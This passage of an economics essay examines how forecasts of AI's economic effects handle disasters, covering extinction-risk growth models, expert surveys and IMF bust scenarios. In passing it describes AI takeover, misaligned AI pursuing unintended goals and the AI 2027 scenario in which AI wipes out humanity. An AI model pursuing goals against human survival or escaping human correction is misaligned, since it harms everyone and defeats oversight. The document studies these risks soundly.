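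The model excludes extinction because b, the fraction of consumption lost in a disaster, has to be less than 1. As b approaches 1, the bracketed term in the formula for the premium grows without limit. With a risk aversion γ of 4, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing 90% of consumption would add 0.9 percentage points to the premium, so share returns can't be used to tell whether disasters are fairly common or extremely rare. The risk of extinction might not affect the premium at all, because extinction would make shares and government bills equally worthless, which gives investors no reason to prefer bills. Barro also left out rare windfalls, on the grounds that they matter much less to people who dislike risk.

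### Trading growth for a chance of extinction

Economists who add AI to models like this usually replace the partial disaster with a total one. Jones did so in a 2024 paper that weighs faster growth against a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. Growiec and Prettner report that his answer depends on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. Enough growth can justify a large risk if more consumption always adds substantially to wellbeing, but if wellbeing levels off, the gains soon shrink and staying alive matters more. Jones also considered an AI that cures diseases, which makes the risk more worth taking because people would gain longer lives as well as more consumption.

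Growiec and Prettner added the possibility that extinction comes later. In their account, disaster requires that transformative AI arrives (with probability p₁), that it takes over the important decisions (p₂), and then either that its goals conflict with human survival from the start (p₃) or that they go wrong later and nobody can correct them (p₄). The probability of doom is:

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

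If all four are 50%, the result is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner asked how much risk an ideal planner, acting for everyone, would accept. They made no forecast of their own.

In the model, wellbeing from consumption C is (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where C is a multiple of the minimum that people need to survive, and extinction counts as zero. When γ is above 1, wellbeing cannot exceed 1/(γ − 1), however rich people become. The planner compares 1.75% growth without an AI takeover to much faster growth after one. The highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction is one minus the ratio of the value of the slow future to the value of the fast one.

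The second column of the table gives results for growth of 30% a year after a takeover, with future wellbeing discounted at 3% a year. The third column gives results of the same calculation with a different starting point.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Highest acceptable extinction risk | The same, if people start at 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | Anything short of certainty |
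| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1% |

Raising γ from 1 to 1.5 reduces the acceptable risk by a factor of 160. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most estimates from people's behaviour are in that range. They admit that these estimates come from individuals' choices about their own money, and that nobody knows whether the same number applies to how humanity should feel about extinction.

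The third column shows a weakness they don't explore. All of their finite results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the minimum needed to survive, which looks much more like a number of dollars a year than a realistic multiple. With a γ of 1.5, people at that level already enjoy 99.5% of the greatest wellbeing possible, so no amount of growth could justify much risk. At 50 times subsistence, they enjoy 86%, and the planner would accept a risk about 30 times as high. A 9% risk of extinction is still far from negligible, and a planner with a γ of 2 would refuse it. But the claim that only a nearly riskless AI is worth building depends as much on this starting point as on risk aversion.

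The planner's choice also depends on when extinction would come. With a γ of 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting makes the distant future count for little. If the danger instead kept growing with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

Even a planner with a γ of 1, who would accept a 45% risk to get the growth, would give up a large share of consumption to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate that removing a 10% risk of immediate extinction would be worth 87.5% of consumption every year. This falls to about 75% if consumption starts at 50 times subsistence. They conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, and this conclusion is less sensitive to the starting level of consumption than the acceptable risks are.

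They model only futures in which consumption grows smoothly forever or grows smoothly until everyone dies. As on the Dallas Fed chart, no path falls by a third and then recovers. They set aside accidents, deliberate misuse and growth that varies from year to year. They also describe, but don't model, a future in which humanity comes to depend on an AI that then stops working, leaving people to rebuild from a much lower level.

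### AI shares as insurance

An economic boom could still be a disaster for most people. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) includes this possibility in a model of share prices. AI agents wrote most of the paper. Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, specified the model and wrote the preface, where he warns that a proposition about households blocking AI development is incorrect as written. The results on share prices don't depend on that proposition.

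In one economic model, each year brings a small chance of a singularity that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the share that goes to ordinary households, so their consumption falls by 25%. The gains go to the owners of AI companies that the public can't invest in. Shares in publicly traded AI companies pay out 3.2 times as much after the singularity, while other shares pay out only 1.2 times as much, so households can use AI shares as partial insurance against this loss.

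If the chance of a singularity is 1% a year and none cause extinction, investors in the model pay 26.5 times annual dividends for AI shares and 13.3 times for other shares. If a fifth of singularities kill everyone, the multiples fall to 20.5 and 12.0. AI shares serve as insurance against a singularity, but insurance is useless after extinction, so a higher risk of extinction makes AI shares cheaper relative to the rest.

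High prices for AI shares could thus reflect fear as well as hope, but they are poor evidence for or against extinction, since speculation could produce the same prices. Chen compares the model with the Nasdaq index, which includes many companies that have little to do with AI, and calls the match imperfect.

This model includes a harm that would show up in GDP as a boom, but no fall in total output short of extinction. Output either grows normally, jumps upward or ends in extinction, so an AI investment bust, a war or a depression can't happen in it.

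### A model with only booms

Wachter and Wachter (2026) present the model that most resembles Barro's in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*. They start from work on rare disasters but write that "we replace disasters with booms". They infer the size of the boom from investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which totaled $155 billion in 2022 and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026.

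The reasoning is that companies wouldn't invest this much unless they expected it to pay. Wachter and Wachter estimate that the five companies had about $620 billion of equipment before the boom. Their actual and projected investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion. To earn a normal return on that much new equipment, the AI sector has to become about 2.7 times as productive.

Two further booms of the same size may follow, in 2029 and 2030, each with a 50% chance. If neither happens, GDP is 5 percentage points higher by 2030 than it would otherwise have been, and if both do, it is 58 points higher. Wachter and Wachter call these the moderate and singularity scenarios, with a transformative scenario in between if only one boom happens. They put the chance of another boom after 2030 at about 4% a year, which they derive from the high price of American shares.

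Every scenario in Wachter and Wachter's model is at least as good as the old trend. They acknowledge that the investment might be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks that companies overbuilt in the late 1990s. In that case, they write, companies could default on their debts and growth would be lower than they estimate. But they don't give this outcome a probability in the model.

It would be hard to tell from a central forecast whether the possibility of a bust had been left out. Suppose a bust has a 20% chance and the three original scenarios share the remaining 80% in their old proportions. The transformative scenario is still the median, as it was with no chance of a bust, so a forecaster who published only the median would have no reason to change it.

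Neither the models of extinction nor the model of booms includes a future with both a boom and a disaster, though a single model easily could. If a boom has a 4% chance each year and a disaster has a 3.6% chance, the rate of consumption disasters in Barro and Ursúa's count, and the two are independent, then the chance of at least one of each in 25 years is about 38%. They probably aren't independent, since a boom in AI could raise or lower the odds of a war or a financial crisis. But futures with both would be fairly common even if AI caused no disasters.

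## What expert surveys and published scenarios say about catastrophe

Forecasters whose growth forecasts include no disaster often report a risk of one when asked directly. The clearest evidence comes from two surveys by the Forecasting Research Institute, one on economic growth and one on major risks from AI.

### The growth question and the disaster question

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The median forecast in every group was that US GDP would grow about 2.5% a year to 2030. The median economist expected 3.3% if AI surpassed people at most cognitive and physical tasks by then.

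The written answers were more pessimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, reports that some economists mentioned existential risk from AI, social collapse and war, particularly if progress was rapid. Even some of the people with the highest growth forecasts thought the United States might no longer exist.

The survey's GDP forecasts could hardly reflect fears of catastrophe. The survey asked economists for a median growth rate, a low figure that growth had a 10% chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a 10% chance of exceeding. Their pooled low figure for 2030 was about 0.7% a year. If an economist whose forecast matched the pooled range, roughly a bell curve, added a 5% chance of collapse, the median would drop by about 0.1 percentage points and the low figure by about 0.5, whether output shrank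 by a third or everyone died. When the economists assumed rapid AI progress, their low figure rose to 1.2%.

The institute also runs a standing panel, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, set up with 339 experts who make new forecasts every month. In May and June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave these probabilities:

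| Catastrophe by | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A 5% chance of mass death by 2050 is compatible with a median growth forecast of 2.5%, because a risk that small barely changes the median.

Calculating an overall risk from this table requires the probability of each kind of progress. A forum post, *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, points out that the panel's report misinterpreted an earlier question on this. The question asked what share of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of events, but the report treated the answers as probabilities of rapid progress. Someone who is sure that 40% of the panel will choose "rapid" may think there is almost no chance that a majority will. The panel's organisers corrected the wording and said their main findings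 stood. The economists in the growth survey gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average. Combining that with the table, and treating all other progress as slow, gives a risk of about 1.6% by 2050.

That could easily be too low, because the panel has underestimated the pace of AI and itself reasons that faster progress means more danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. In May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

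Some harms experts forecast would never appear in GDP. If progress is rapid, the median expert sees roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040. The same panel expects large benefits from rapid progress, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* mentions a ten-year jump in life expectancy. A central forecast can therefore hide very good outcomes as well as very bad ones.

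### Twenty-four risks on a five-level scale

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much more alarming numbers. It was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds in late 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed every round.

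For each risk in their field, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. This is better than asking for a single rating, because someone who expects moderate harm can still report a small chance of catastrophic harm. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society, such as a global collapse of democracy.

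Experts answered twice, once assuming that governments and companies would add no new AI-specific protections, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for five of the 24 risks.

| Risk, 2025–2030 | No new protections | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 22% | 12% |
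| People using AI for weapons or cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power and wealth | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI, which pursues unintended goals | 17% | 9% |
| Competition that leads developers to release unsafe AI | 17% | 7% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without new protections. With pragmatic efforts, they put five risks at 10% or higher and all 24 at 5% or higher. The difference is weak evidence about what any particular policy would achieve, because the study's description of the efforts was deliberately brief and experts may have imagined different ones.

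Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the probability that at least one of these catastrophes would happen, and they warn against inferring a high one from the separate figures. If 24 independent risks each had a 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 71%. But if the same events would cause all of them, the overall chance could be as low as 12%, the highest figure for any single risk.

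"Catastrophic" covers a very wide range here. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's US GDP, or a thirtieth of what Barro and Ursúa would count as an economic disaster in the United States. It would be invisible on a long-run plot with any axis. Losses could also reach that total without any unusual event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects $35 billion in 2028 even if AI progress is slow. At that pace, losses from 2026 to 2030 would exceed $150 billion. AI would cause only some of them, but an expert who counted accumulated losses could reach the $100 billion threshold through ordinary fraud.

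The five-level scale may have raised the answers too. When people divide probability among a list of options, they tend to drift towards an even split, which here would give each level 20%. An expert who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2%, but answers halfway between that and an even split, will say 11%. The experts' figures fell a long way when they assumed pragmatic efforts, so they weren't simply splitting their points evenly. Still, the method is poorly suited to small risks. Someone who believes the chance is one in 10,000 and answers in whole points has to choose between zero and 1%.

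Averaging raises the figures further. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the average is 10% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were, and they published averages, whereas the institute's panel reports medians.

That panel's question about a single AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage shows how much such choices might matter. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, with about a quarter of that chance, or roughly 16%, falling before the end of 2031. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities alone had a 22% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even though the threshold was a million deaths, 20,000 times higher. The Delphi definition also includes political and social harms, which could explain part of the difference, so a planner shouldn't use the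 22% as the probability of a million deaths.

The study's sample of experts also wasn't random. Some nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these people may be more worried than other experts. Of the 826 people invited through the two recruitment channels the researchers could track, 163 took part. The response rate was lower for the growth survey, which 147 of 4,866 invited experts completed. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and region, which barely changed the results, but this can't correct for any difference in worry about AI between those who responded and those who didn't.

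### Why superforecasters and experts still disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to try to narrow disagreements about long-term dangers. The 169 participants, who were superforecasters and domain experts, forecast these dangers and earned rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance that, by 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

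Part of that eightfold gap came from disagreement over whether very powerful AI would arrive at all, since superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate when they assumed it would exist by 2070. But Sarma and colleagues note that the two groups still disagreed substantially about AI after months of structured discussion. Selection may have widened the gap, because about half of the experts dropped out, compared with about a fifth of the superforecasters.

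A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The concerned group were all domain experts, while most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

Track records don't yet show which group to believe. By mid-2025, the institute could score the tournament's forecasts on 38 near-term questions, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall. This undercuts the usual reason for preferring the superforecasters' lower figures, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher ones are right, because skill at predicting events two years away may not carry over to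 judging the odds of extinction.

Waiting won't do much to settle the disagreement either. The sceptics gave a 99.88% chance of no existential catastrophe by 2100, and the concerned group gave 80%. If none happens, the evidence will favour the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25, which would persuade hardly anyone to change sides. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by a factor of 167, but there might be no survivors to compare the forecasts.

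Superforecasters and experts both expect serious accidents or attacks involving AI, but they disagree about whether AI could kill a large share of humanity. In 2026, superforecasters' median probability for the smaller event, with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, was 70%, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public.

### An AI bust in the official outlooks

Official economic forecasts now include bad outcomes from AI, but mostly not catastrophes. In January 2026, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026) forecast global growth of 3.3% for the year and warned that investors might lose confidence in AI. It cited a scenario in which AI share prices fall moderately, borrowing becomes harder across the economy, and global growth in 2026 is 0.4 percentage points lower.

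By October, IMF economists were considering a worse outcome as one of three scenarios. 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese news report based on Wall Street Journal coverage, summarises them. In the first, AI raises productivity, and growth is strong with inflation under control. In the second, AI delivers what people hope for, but shortages of chips and other equipment push up inflation and interest rates along the way. In the third, AI or its profits disappoint, and investors pull out. US investment falls, Asian exports suffer, share prices plunge, and global growth in 2028 is up to 1.3 points lower.

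The world economy would probably still be growing. The IMF's baseline forecast for growth in 2027 is 3.4% (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If the 2028 baseline is similar, the bust would reduce growth to about 2.1%. That would be a bad year for many countries and could be a disaster for some, but a world plot with a logarithmic axis would show only a slightly flatter stretch. Yet the lost 1.3% of world output is about $1.5 trillion, 15 times the Delphi study's financial threshold for a catastrophe.

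The size seems plausible for a fall in investment. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will average about 3.6% of GDP a year through 2032. If half of that spending stopped, US demand would immediately fall by 1.8% of GDP, before any effect from lower share prices. Asia would bear some of the loss because it supplies much of the equipment. South Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier.

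The IMF stressed that the bust was not a forecast and didn't say which scenario was most likely. It also noted that an out-of-control AI system or a devastating cyberattack could destroy confidence in AI. The scenario covers such an event as a trigger for a financial slump but doesn't measure the direct harm, which could be much larger.

### Scenarios without odds

Reports about AI capabilities tend to have the opposite gap, describing futures in detail but including no economic fall. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) presents four scenarios that the OECD developed for AI progress to 2030: it stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace, or accelerates until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. The report calls all four plausible but doesn't assign them probabilities.

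Showing four paths improves on a single line because it makes a plateau and an acceleration equally visible. But none of the four shows capability falling. The worst is a stall, which people worried about AI might welcome. Bengio and colleagues list a collapse in AI investment as one possible cause of the stall, without estimating what it would do to jobs or incomes. They discuss cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control at length in a separate chapter, but the four paths don't show how likely those harms would be on each.

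In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that runs from existing AI through the automation of AI research. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Sarma and colleagues call the scenario the most detailed public account of the view that building larger systems will soon produce human-level AI. The project also publishes probabilities for when AI will reach various capabilities, but the scenario doesn't give a probability for its fatal ending.

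The project's forecasters extend METR's time-horizon trend and are also among the people most worried about extinction, so drawing a trend line hasn't hidden the danger from them. This is some evidence against the strong claim about trend plots, but they are only one group, and none of the surveys reports whether respondents who rely more on trends give lower odds of catastrophe. A future survey could easily add that comparison.

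Sarma and colleagues, who warned that extrapolation "assumes continuity", suggest using forecasts to choose which scenarios to prepare for. Governments plan for a terrorist attack or a war over Taiwan without agreeing on its probability. This works for deciding which emergencies need a plan, but is less useful for deciding how much to spend on each, because that depends on the odds as well as the damage.

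The table compares the worst AI outcome that each forecast describes.

| Forecast | Worst case | Probability | Size | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm from one risk | Up to 22% by 2030 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion or similar | Not given |
| Forecasting Research Institute, risk survey | Mass death caused by AI | 5% by 2050 if progress is rapid | Over 10% of humanity | Deaths within five years; recovery not given |
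| Karger and colleagues | Slow growth | 10% | Growth of 0.7% a year or less | Five-year average |
| Bengio and colleagues, four paths | AI progress stalls | Not given | No economic loss given | To 2030 |
| *AI 2027* | Extinction | Not given | Everyone | Permanent |
| 凤凰网, on the IMF's scenarios | AI investment bust | Not given | Up to 1.3 points off global growth | Only 2028 given |

Only the surveys give probabilities, and only *AI 2027* indicates how long the damage would last, because that damage is extinction, which is permanent. The cost of a smaller disaster depends heavily on how long it lasts. If the IMF's bust lowered world output by 1.3%, a permanent loss would cost about two-thirds of a year's output, assuming 2% growth and a 4% discount rate. A steady recovery over five years would reduce that cost to about 3% of a year's output.

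## Forecasting practices that keep large falls visible

Forecasters can keep the trend line and still show large falls. Some methods only require adding a panel to a chart, but others require estimating probabilities that nobody will be able to check for decades.

### Plotting the same data four ways

A logarithmic plot shows whether growth is steady and lets readers compare falls from different eras. A linear plot of the same data shows how much a fall would cost in dollars. Publishing both is easy, but readers can't measure a fall accurately by eye on either, so it helps to add panels showing yearly growth and drawdown.

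The drawdown in any year is the gap between the highest value so far and that year's value, divided by the highest value so far. The table shows the drawdown for a made-up series.

| Year | Income | Growth | Highest so far | Drawdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | 100 | 0% |
| 2 | 104 | 4.0% | 104 | 0% |
| 3 | 98 | −5.8% | 104 | 5.8% |
| 4 | 90 | −8.2% | 104 | 13.5% |
| 5 | 95 | 5.6% | 104 | 8.7% |
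| 6 | 103 | 8.4% | 104 | 1.0% |
| 7 | 106 | 2.9% | 106 | 0% |

Income never falls by 10% in a single year, so someone looking only at annual growth would see two bad years. But the drawdown from the peak reaches 13.5%, which is enough to count as an economic disaster, and income stays below that peak for four years.

A drawdown panel also makes a fall look much larger. If its axis runs from 0 to 40%, the American Depression takes up 72% of the height, compared with 12% on the logarithmic plot. But an axis that is too short can exaggerate small falls. If the axis stopped at 5%, the 4% fall of 2007–09 would look larger than the Depression does on the 40% axis. Using one scale for every country and period avoids this. Barro and Ursúa did so for their logarithmic graphs of 24 countries and told readers that a movement of 0.1 on the axis meant a change of about 10%.

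The drawdown panel does not show slower growth, setbacks in a frontier series or any loss that remains after income passes its old peak. To show lasting damage, a forecaster needs another line for the gap between income and its earlier trend, and has to decide how to fit that trend. The first year of data always counts as a peak, so a series that starts in the middle of a slump understates the fall.

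Nobody appears to have tested whether people forecast better after seeing a drawdown panel. The case for including one rests on the arithmetic and on the trouble readers have with logarithmic axes.

### Adding disasters to a 25-year forecast

A single forecast path shows no falls unless the forecaster predicts when they will happen, so adding panels to the plot is not enough. Forecasters can instead give the chance of a fall of at least a stated size within the forecast period and estimate how long it would last.

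Suppose output starts at 100 and grows 2% a year. Each year there is a 3.5% chance of a disaster that permanently destroys 21% of output, which matches the rate and average size of GDP disasters since 1870. For simplicity, each disaster happens all at once and doesn't interrupt growth. The chance of exactly k disasters in 25 years is:

(number of ways to choose k years out of 25) × 0.035^k × 0.965^(25−k)

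Output after k disasters is 100 × 1.02²⁵ × 0.79^k. The last column of the table assumes that the economy recovers half of each loss by year 25, so each disaster lowers output by 10.5% in the long run.

| Disasters in 25 years | Chance | Final output, losses permanent | Final output, half recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 164 | 164 |
| One | 37% | 130 | 147 |
| Two | 16% | 102 | 131 |
| Three or more | 6% | 81 or less | 118 or less |

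Over 25 years without disasters, output grows 1.64-fold. The chance of two or more disasters in that period is about 22%, and two disasters with permanent losses leave output almost where it began.

The median forecast hides most of this. For the first 19 years, the chance of having had no disaster is above 50%, so the possibility of disasters, whatever their size, doesn't change the median. In year 20 the chance drops below 50%, and in this simple model the median falls by about a fifth, although nothing special happens that year. Two forecasters could therefore publish the same median path to 2045 even if one thinks a disaster by then is about as likely as not and the other has never considered one.

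The assumption about recovery affects the worst outcomes much more than the median. If half of each loss is temporary, the median in year 25 rises from 130 to 147. The chance of ending up poorer than at the start falls from 6% to about 0.15%, because that outcome now requires five disasters instead of three. A forecaster who reports a small chance of being poorer after 25 years should therefore say how much recovery they assumed.

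"Duration" can also mean the time output takes to reach its lowest point, regain its old peak, or return to its old path. The average historical GDP disaster took 3.5 years to reach its lowest point. If a 21% loss is permanent, output growing at 2% a year takes another 12 years to regain its old peak. If half of the loss is recovered over five years, it takes about six years. Output does not return to its old path in either case.

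A forecast like this can easily count disasters twice. The historical average growth rate of about 2% already includes them, but the example uses 2% for years without them. If the losses are permanent, disasters lower average growth in the example by about 0.8 percentage points a year, so a forecaster who starts from a historical average of 2% should raise growth in disaster-free years to about 2.8%. At that rate, output roughly doubles over 25 years without disasters, and with two disasters it ends about 25% above its starting level. The example also assumes that the odds of disaster never change, although disasters have clustered in some eras.

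### Growth-at-risk

Some forecasters try to estimate how the odds of a large fall change from one quarter to the next. The best-known method comes from *Vulnerable Growth* (Adrian, Boyarchenko and Giannone, 2016), which the American Economic Review published in 2019. *The Term Structure of Growth-at-Risk* (Adrian, Grinberg and colleagues, 2018) defines growth-at-risk as the growth rate at the 5th percentile of the forecast, meaning that growth has a 5% chance of being lower.

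The method relies on quantile regression, which can fit a line near the bottom of the data, whereas an ordinary regression line runs through the middle. A quantile regression for the 5th percentile penalises a point below the line 19 times as much as a point the same distance above it. If five of 100 points lie below the line, raising it slightly increases the penalty for those points in proportion to 5 × 0.95 and reduces the penalty for the points above in proportion to 95 × 0.05. These changes cancel out, so the line stays where it is, with 5% of the points below it.

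Adrian and his co-authors used two predictors: current GDP growth and a Chicago Fed index of 105 measures of financial conditions, including those in debt and equity markets. They estimated lines for the 5th, 25th, 75th and 95th percentiles of future GDP growth. For each quarter, they fitted the four percentiles with a type of smooth curve that can lean to one side and have fat tails. They used the curve to calculate the expected shortfall, the average growth across the worst 5% of outcomes.

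The plain-language article *Vulnerable Growth* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018) explains that the bad end of the growth forecast moves a great deal with financial conditions, while the good end hardly moves. Tighter conditions go with both lower average growth and more variable growth. Suppose growth follows a bell curve, and its average falls from 3% to 1.5% while its standard deviation rises from 1.5 to 2.4 percentage points. The 95th percentile stays at about 5.5% because the two changes cancel out. At the 5th percentile, known as growth-at-risk, they add up, and growth falls from 0.5% to −2.4%. A chart of the average alone would show a fall of 1.5 points, about half the fall at the 5th percentile.

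To test the method, Adrian and colleagues estimated it on data from 1973 to 1992, made a forecast, added a quarter of data and repeated the process up to 2015. The resulting percentiles were almost the same as those estimated from the full data, even though the early estimates couldn't include the crisis of 2007–09. The share of outcomes below each of the lower percentiles was also close to what it should have been. But the test used revised GDP figures, which weren't available when each forecast would have been made.

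Critics doubt that the method gives much warning. In *When Is Growth at Risk?* (2020), Plagborg-Møller, Reichlin and colleagues studied 13 advanced economies and concluded that no predictor they tried gave robust and precise advance warning of tail risks. Financial indicators added little to what other economic data already showed. When COVID-19 arrived, the version with financial data showed growth worsening sooner, but no version predicted anything close to the size of the fall. Plagborg-Møller had already pointed out in an earlier *Discussion* (2019) that the method scored better because it was more precise in normal times, not in bad ones.

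Simpler methods may do just as well. *Backtesting global Growth-at-Risk* (Brownlees and Souza, 2021) compared quantile regression with GARCH, a standard model that widens its forecast range after recent large surprises. Across 24 OECD countries, GARCH was about as accurate as quantile regression and, if anything, slightly more so. *Financial conditions and growth at risk in Italy* (2019) found that growth-at-risk models partly predicted Italy's slowdowns after 2008, but that their forecasts were volatile and tended to overstate the chance of a recession.

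Later research is more favourable. *Machine-learning Growth at Risk* (Adrian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that financial indicators still helped to predict bad outcomes after controlling for many other economic variables, and that labour-market and housing data helped too. The paper mostly forecasts monthly industrial production instead of quarterly GDP, because its simulations showed that this kind of method does poorly in the tails when there are few observations. *Robust Econometrics for Growth-at-Risk* (2025) reports a new version whose predicted ranges contained actual growth about as often as they should have.

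The shortage of bad quarters limits all of these methods. Of the 172 quarters from 1973 to 2015, only about nine can lie below a 5% line, and several of those come from the same recessions. Adding predictors makes the problem worse. *Reading the Room with AI* (2026) says that an ordinary quantile regression with 123 predictors and a few hundred quarters "fits the sample and forecasts nothing", so researchers have to shrink the estimated effects towards zero.

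The IMF uses growth-at-risk to judge threats to global financial stability. In October 2025 it estimated a 5% chance that global growth would be below 0.5% a year later, according to Ahram Online's *IMF warns of elevated financial stability risks amid asset overvaluation, rising debt*. A year later, the IMF expected growth of 3.1% for 2026, as 耿 and 刘 (2026) report in *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*. They also list the three main risks in the IMF's new stability report: a fall in the prices of AI-related assets, made worse by borrowing and concentrated holdings; a jump in government borrowing costs; and cyberattacks.

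If AI shares crashed, growth-at-risk would probably worsen, but perhaps only once the crash had begun. Plagborg-Møller and co-authors found that markets price the risk of a recession "only once they see it". The method also forecasts a quarter or a year ahead using data from ordinary recessions, so it provides almost no information about the risk of a world war or an AI catastrophe in 2040.

### Frequency and severity

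Insurers face a similar problem with hurricanes and earthquakes, and they usually split it into two questions: how often events happen and how much each one costs. The simplest model of this kind is called a compound Poisson process. Total losses up to time t are:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events by time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. Events arrive at random at a constant average rate. The average loss per year is the average number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event.

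Suppose an event happens once every five years on average. Of these events, 90% cost $1 billion, 9% cost $10 billion and 1% cost $1 trillion. The average event costs $11.8 billion, so average losses are about $2.4 billion a year. But 85% of that comes from the trillion-dollar event, which happens once every 500 years on average. An insurer with ten years of records has a 98% chance of having no such event in them, and would then probably estimate average losses of about $0.4 billion a year, less than a sixth of the true figure.

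The shape of the severity curve matters just as much. If the average loss is $1 billion, about one event in 22,000 costs more than $10 billion under an exponential curve, the simplest choice, compared with one in 400 under a power law with an exponent of 2.

The simple model also assumes that one loss doesn't make others more likely. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million from an AI failure. If the failures are independent, total losses average $100 million a year and rarely exceed $200 million. If all the firms use the same model and fail together, the average is still $100 million a year, but it comes from a $10 billion loss in one year out of 100 and no losses in the other 99. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments of the large models that AI agents depend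 on, so simultaneous failures are a realistic worry.

Indirect damage can be much larger than the losses insurers first count. Trout and colleagues warn that an AI catastrophe with only about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars of GDP if it caused an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew coverage. They compare this with the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when the collapse of terrorism insurance froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

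### Written scenarios as missing data

Forecasters have no baseline frequency or severity for AI catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes filling this gap with written scenarios. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. It calls the mistake of relying only on the first group the Lucretius problem.

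Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write detailed accounts of how an AI catastrophe might happen. Insurance underwriters would then estimate the probability and cost of each one, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat this regularly so that fewer catastrophes remain unimagined. The writers and underwriters would work independently, which seems wise because someone who has spent weeks making a story convincing may start to think it likely. Carpenter and colleagues also argue that the process can calm excessive fears, because people have to turn a vague dread into a specific chain of events before anyone gives it a probability.

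Their precedent is an American programme for terrorism insurance. In 2024 it asked large insurers to imagine a car bomb exploding at a particular street corner in Atlanta and spreading radioactive caesium over the north-east of the city. The scenario specified the wind speed and the weight of the explosives, and insurers had to estimate property damage, the cost of interrupted business and workers' compensation claims.

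This is a good precedent for estimating severity but a weaker one for frequency. In the terrorism exercise, insurers received a specified event and estimated what it would cost. An insurer can look up which buildings it covers near that corner. Nobody has a comparable list for estimating the chance that an AI system helps someone release a pathogen. That chance is the hardest number to estimate in the AI version, and the precedent doesn't supply it.

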